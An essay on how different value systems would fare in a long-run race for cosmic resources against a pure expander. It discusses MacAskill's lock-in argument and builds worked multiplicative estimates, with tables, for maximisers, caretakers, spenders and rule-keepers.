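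The future may also not stay open if people leave it alone. MacAskill argues that values have changed so much in the past partly because the powerful died, could not fully control the next generation's values, and could not build institutions that reliably served their goals after their deaths. Advanced AI might remove all these limits. A ruler could live on as software or staff an army with copies of himself, and people could edit their own minds so that no evidence would ever change their religion. Even a peaceful division of the stars could have permanent effects if owners could easily defend their shares.

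In Forethought's essay, MacAskill uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" for the way short-lived power could become permanent. A government that is secure for 10 years might use them to secure itself for another 20, then another 40. If each period is twice as long as the last, 27 periods cover more than a billion years. With a 5% risk of failure in each period, the government has a 25% chance of lasting that long. If the risk starts at 5% and halves each period, the chance is about 90%. So a government has to keep getting safer, which is plausible if technology keeps improving its defences but much less so if its rivals benefit equally.

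MacAskill guesses that about a third of the expected variance in the value of the future will disappear this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI disempowering people. I would not put much weight on the number, but his argument supports part of each side. He shares some of Hanson's fear of freezing values too early, since moral progress may depend on new generations that nobody designed to agree with their elders. If nobody acts to keep future options open, though, the people who happen to hold power at the time may eliminate them.

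### A discount on worth, not on amount

When the builder misunderstands its goal, the pure expander does not get any more galaxies. The loss therefore does not belong in the tax. It reduces what the builder's galaxies are worth to the people whose values it was meant to serve:

value kept = (1 − tax) × w

Here w is the average value of a unit of the builder's resources, as a fraction of its value if used as the builder intended. If the builder loses 26% of its resources to early spending and w is 0.8, it keeps 59% of the value. Unlike a share of resources, w can be negative, because someone who captures the goal might use the galaxies to do harm. It can also be above 1 if reflection leads to a better use for them.

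How much value is lost when a goal is slightly misunderstood depends on the goal. A hospital that differs a little from what was intended may still cure most of its patients. But *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”* reports that one essay in his series argues that the best possible future is probably a very narrow target. For someone whose values are that hard to satisfy, a goal that was nearly right could lose most of what mattered.

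The discount also depends on whether the result is judged by the original goal or by the goal that the people who set it would have held after reflection. Suppose there is a 40% chance that reflection would change their minds, and that if it did, what either version of the goal produces would be worth only 30% as much when judged by the other. Suppose also a 10% chance that somebody takes control of the reflection and makes the result worthless. These numbers are invented, and they ignore any value lost in translating the goal.

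| Design | w, judged by the original goal | w, judged by the goal after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| A fully stated goal | 1 | 0.72 |
| A process of reflection | 0.65 | 0.90 |

Neither design is better by both standards. Someone sure that people should never suffer might reasonably write that into the probe and leave the details of a good life to reflection. But if the risk of capture were above 28%, the stated goal would be better even by the standard of the people who had reflected. The same calculation works for probes that wait for later orders, except that the risk of capture then has to include everything that could go wrong at home while they wait.

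An average w of 0.7 can mean either that every galaxy is a little disappointing or that there is a 30% chance the whole project is worthless because every copy shares the same misunderstanding. The builder could reduce the risk of total failure by using three different designs, each in a third of its probes. If each design has a 70% chance of working and they fail independently, the average stays at 0.7, but the chance that all three fail drops from 30% to 2.7%. They might not fail independently, though, because a coup before the launch could corrupt all three.

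## Worked estimates for four sets of values

The hospital builder could lose a little at every stage, for example by running an early clinic, checking its successors and guarding what it holds. Its total loss comes from multiplying the fractions it keeps:

share kept = early spending × growth × copying × travel × defence

Each term covers one disadvantage and is the fraction of the pure expander's holdings that the builder would end up with if it had no other. The tax is one minus the product of the terms. If the terms are 95% for early spending, 90% for slower growth and 80% for defence, and the builder loses nothing else, it ends up with about 68% of the pure expander's holdings, so the tax is about 32%.

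Multiplying this share by w, the discount for a goal that has lost some of its meaning, gives the value that the builder keeps.

### When losses can be multiplied

The shares left after each loss can be multiplied together when each loss takes a fraction of what the others leave. Suppose an agent spends 10% of its income and grows 1% more slowly than its rival. Over the 30.6 e-foldings of growth from the 2025 energy supply to the Sun's total output, the agent ends up with 3.5% of the rival's holdings if the two shares are multiplied. The exact answer is 3.6%, because the slowdown affects only the income the agent reinvests.

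The easiest mistake is to enter one cost under two headings. Carlsmith points out that agents who don't mind value drift save whatever others spend on preventing it. That spending could go under growth, because it slows the agent down, or under copying, because it protects the copies. If it takes 1% of income throughout the race, the tax is 26%, but entering it under both headings gives 46%. Guards that an agent pays for during the race could also be counted twice, under early spending and defence.

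Two risks can also share a cause. If copying faults and failed defences each have an independent 10% chance of ruining the agent, it survives both 81% of the time. If both would result from the same software bug, and that bug has a 10% chance of occurring, the agent survives 90% of the time.

The travel term needs the most care because it can depend on the terms before it. An agent with less energy at launch may send slower probes, so its travel loss has to be calculated from its earlier losses.

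### Four groups against a pure expander

Each of these groups starts with the same resources as a pure expander and keeps its terminal goals fixed:

- Maximisers want as many happy lives as possible, anywhere and at any time, so they spend nothing on them until growth ends.
- Caretakers give living people a fixed amount equal to 5% of the group's starting income, and they keep the Earth.
- Spenders always use 10% of their income for present enjoyment.
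- Rule-keepers refuse to lie, steal or conquer, which slows their growth by 1%.

The table shows what fraction each group keeps at each step.

| Input | Maximisers | Caretakers | Spenders | Rule-keepers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of growth, in e-foldings | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 | Measured start and end; guess that growth gets there |
| Early spending | 100% | 95% | 4.7% | 100% | Derived from the spending rule |
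| Growth: rules about means | 100% | 100% | 100% | 74% | Derived from a guessed 1% slowdown |
| Growth: delay from sparing the Earth | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | Guessed |
| Growth: checking new designs | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% | Derived from guessed delays |
| Copying and learning | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Derived from guessed fault rates |
| Travel | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Guessed |
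| Defence: cost of guarding | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | Guessed |
| **Share kept if defence is cheap** | **94%** | **89%** | **4.4%** | **69%** | Product |
| Defence: chance that it is cheap | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | Guessed |
| **Average share kept** | **75%** | **71%** | **3.5%** | **56%** | Product |
| Worth of what is kept (w) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Guessed |
| **Value kept** | **60%** | **57%** | **2.8%** | **44%** | Product |

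The growth stage alone would leave the four groups with about 100%, 95%, 5% and 74%. The other terms lower these figures, and most of them are guesses. The only measured quantities are the world's energy supply and the Sun's output.

The figure for checking assumes 20 redesigns, each of which takes a month to check and can be copied as soon as the expander has it. The figure for copying and learning assumes that one new copy in a thousand acquires a different goal and grows 10% faster, but that its neighbours catch it within one e-folding on average. The figure for travel assumes that both sides' probes go at the highest speed they can survive, and that each side wins galaxies in proportion to the energy it puts into launching probes. The figure for guarding assumes that an attacker has to spend 1,000 units to overcome each unit of defence.

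The 80% chance that defence takes few resources comes from one reader's guess about war in space. In the table, a group loses everything if defence takes more. That is probably too pessimistic for the maximisers, who can attack first and might still keep about 94% on average, but not for rule-keepers who refuse to attack first.

The table slightly overstates how well groups that lose everything fare relative to the expander, because it leaves out what the expander gains by conquering them. Including those gains would lower the holdings of a peaceful group of maximisers from 75% to 63% of the expander's average holdings.

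### What sparing the Earth adds

The caretakers' 1% loss from sparing the Earth depends on how fast industry can grow without it. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a way to build solar collectors around the Sun with material from Mercury. Machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the energy to mine the planet and launch the material into orbit, where it becomes more collectors. Even if each batch takes five years to process, the energy from the new collectors speeds up the mining enough to take Mercury apart in just over 31 years.

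The collecting area grows by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁶, or 38 e-foldings, averaging one every ten months. The caretakers could therefore do nearly all their growing without damaging the Earth. But at that pace, a delay of three days would lose them 1%, a month 10% and a year about 70%. An expander that stripped the Earth to reach Mercury a year earlier would gain far more from the early start than from the Earth's materials.

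The loss from the caretakers' fixed energy claim is also small only because people live frugally. Food for 8 billion people would take 4% of the 2025 energy supply, so a 5% claim leaves little for anything else. If people claimed half the supply from the start, the caretakers would lose half their final holdings. They would lose much less by raising the claim later. If people lived on 5% for three e-foldings and then went back to using as much energy as the whole world used in 2025, the caretakers' final holdings would be just under 10% smaller.

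### Which input matters most

The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows the average share each group keeps, before the discount for lost meaning.

| Change | Maximisers | Caretakers | Spenders | Rule-keepers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 71% | 3.5% | 56% |
| Growth lasts 10 e-foldings | 75% | 71% | 28% | 68% |
| Growth lasts 56 e-foldings | 75% | 71% | 0.3% | 43% |
| Caretakers spend 5% of income throughout; spenders pay a fixed 10% of starting income | 75% | 16% | 68% | 56% |
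| Defence is certainly cheap | 94% | 89% | 4.4% | 69% |
| Defence has a 50% chance of being cheap | 47% | 44% | 2.2% | 35% |
| Each checked design has to build on the last | 44% | 41% | 2.1% | 32% |
| Energy limits probe speed, and launch plans are secret | 71% | 64% | 1.8% | 43% |
| Energy limits probe speed, and launch plans are open | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |

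For the two groups that spend early, the form of the spending matters more than the chance that defence takes few resources. If the spenders spent a fixed amount instead, their share would rise about 19-fold. If the caretakers spent a constant share of income, their share would fall by more than three-quarters. The length of the race greatly affects the spenders' share but hardly affects that of a group that spends a fixed amount. If the race started from Armstrong and Sandberg's square kilometre of panels, with 38 e-foldings to go, the spenders would keep 1.6% and the rule-keepers 51%.

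The maximisers spend nothing early, so the length of the race and the form of spending do not affect them. Their share depends mostly on whether defence takes few resources and whether they can keep up with new designs while checking them. The rule-keepers' share falls by 35 percentage points if the chance that defence takes few resources drops from 100% to 50%, and by 25 points if the race lengthens from 10 to 56 e-foldings.

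The way rivals compete for distant galaxies could matter more than any of these. Suppose energy limits the speed of the probes, and the rule-keepers have 74% as much energy as the expander at launch. If both sides kept their plans secret, the rule-keepers would win about 37% of the galaxies and the expander 63%, so the rule-keepers would have 59% as many as the expander. If each side could see the other's plans, the rule-keepers would get almost nothing.

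Even the maximisers would then lose almost everything, because spending a few weeks checking new designs leaves them with about 5% less energy than the expander. If they could match its energy exactly, they would keep their half and lose almost nothing.

There is some reason to expect the milder contest that the main estimates assume. Within hours or months, one star can supply enough energy to launch probes to every reachable galaxy, so both sides could wait to launch until their probes can travel at the highest speed they can survive. But both sides would need a star's output and access to the best probe designs.

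Each estimate also assumes a single opponent. When asked after his talk, Carlsmith doubted that competitiveness forms a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. The rule-keepers' 56% therefore does not measure how they would do against the caretakers, or against several rivals at once. Carlsmith also mentions that some values may be easier to persuade people of than others. The product leaves this out because a value-stable agent cannot be talked out of its goals, but it could change how much each group has when the race begins.

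### What the final share is worth to each group

The w of 0.8 used for all four groups is only a placeholder. Maximisers depend heavily on whether their idea of a happy life still makes sense by the time they act on it. Rule-keepers could have the same problem with their ends, but they can tell during the race whether they are keeping their rules.

The caretakers and spenders want some things that happen before the race ends. If the Earth survives and its people are well, the caretakers have most of what they wanted, and their remaining resources are useful mainly for protecting it. But if an attacker destroys the Earth, they can't replace it, however many galaxies they hold. They should therefore worry more about the chance that their defences fail than about whether they keep 71% or 89% of the expander's holdings.

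The spenders may not mind losing the future to the expander if all they wanted was to enjoy themselves along the way.

Christiano suggests in *Why might the future be good?* that altruistic preferences might create most of the world's value, by his standards, even if altruists controlled only 1% of its resources. If he is right, the maximisers could lose a very large share of their resources to competition and still produce most of what he cares about. But they would produce less of it, because half the resources would make only about half as many happy lives.

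### How the spenders could cap their spending

The spenders could keep a much larger share without giving up the enjoyment they already have. They would spend 10% of their income for a while, then hold the yearly amount steady and reinvest everything above it. If they do this after the expander has grown by n e-foldings, the share they keep after early spending is:

share kept = e^(−0.1n) × 0.9

The exponential term accounts for what they lose before the cap, and the 0.9 accounts for a fixed bill equal to 10% of their income from then on. The table leaves out their other losses.

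| When they cap their spending | Share kept after early spending | Yearly spending at the end, compared with the first year |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | The same |
| After 1 e-folding | 81% | 2.5 times as much |
| After 3 e-foldings | 67% | 15 times as much |
| After 10 e-foldings | 33% | 8,100 times as much |
| Never | 4.7% | About 900 billion times as much |

If they also halved their spending at the start, their case would match the caretakers' 5% claim, and they would keep 95%. They could instead wait three e-foldings before capping their spending. That would let them spend 15 times as much each year as they did at first and still finish with 14 times as much as if they had never capped it.

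A cap helps only people who care what happens after the race. Those who insist on enjoying a tenth of whatever they have would give up exactly what they want by accepting a cap. How much it would affect people alive today depends on the speed of growth. At 1.7% a year, a cap after three e-foldings would begin in about 180 years, so nobody alive today would have to give up anything. If industry doubled every year, the cap would begin in a little over four years, and people would have to turn down increases they could otherwise expect to live to enjoy.
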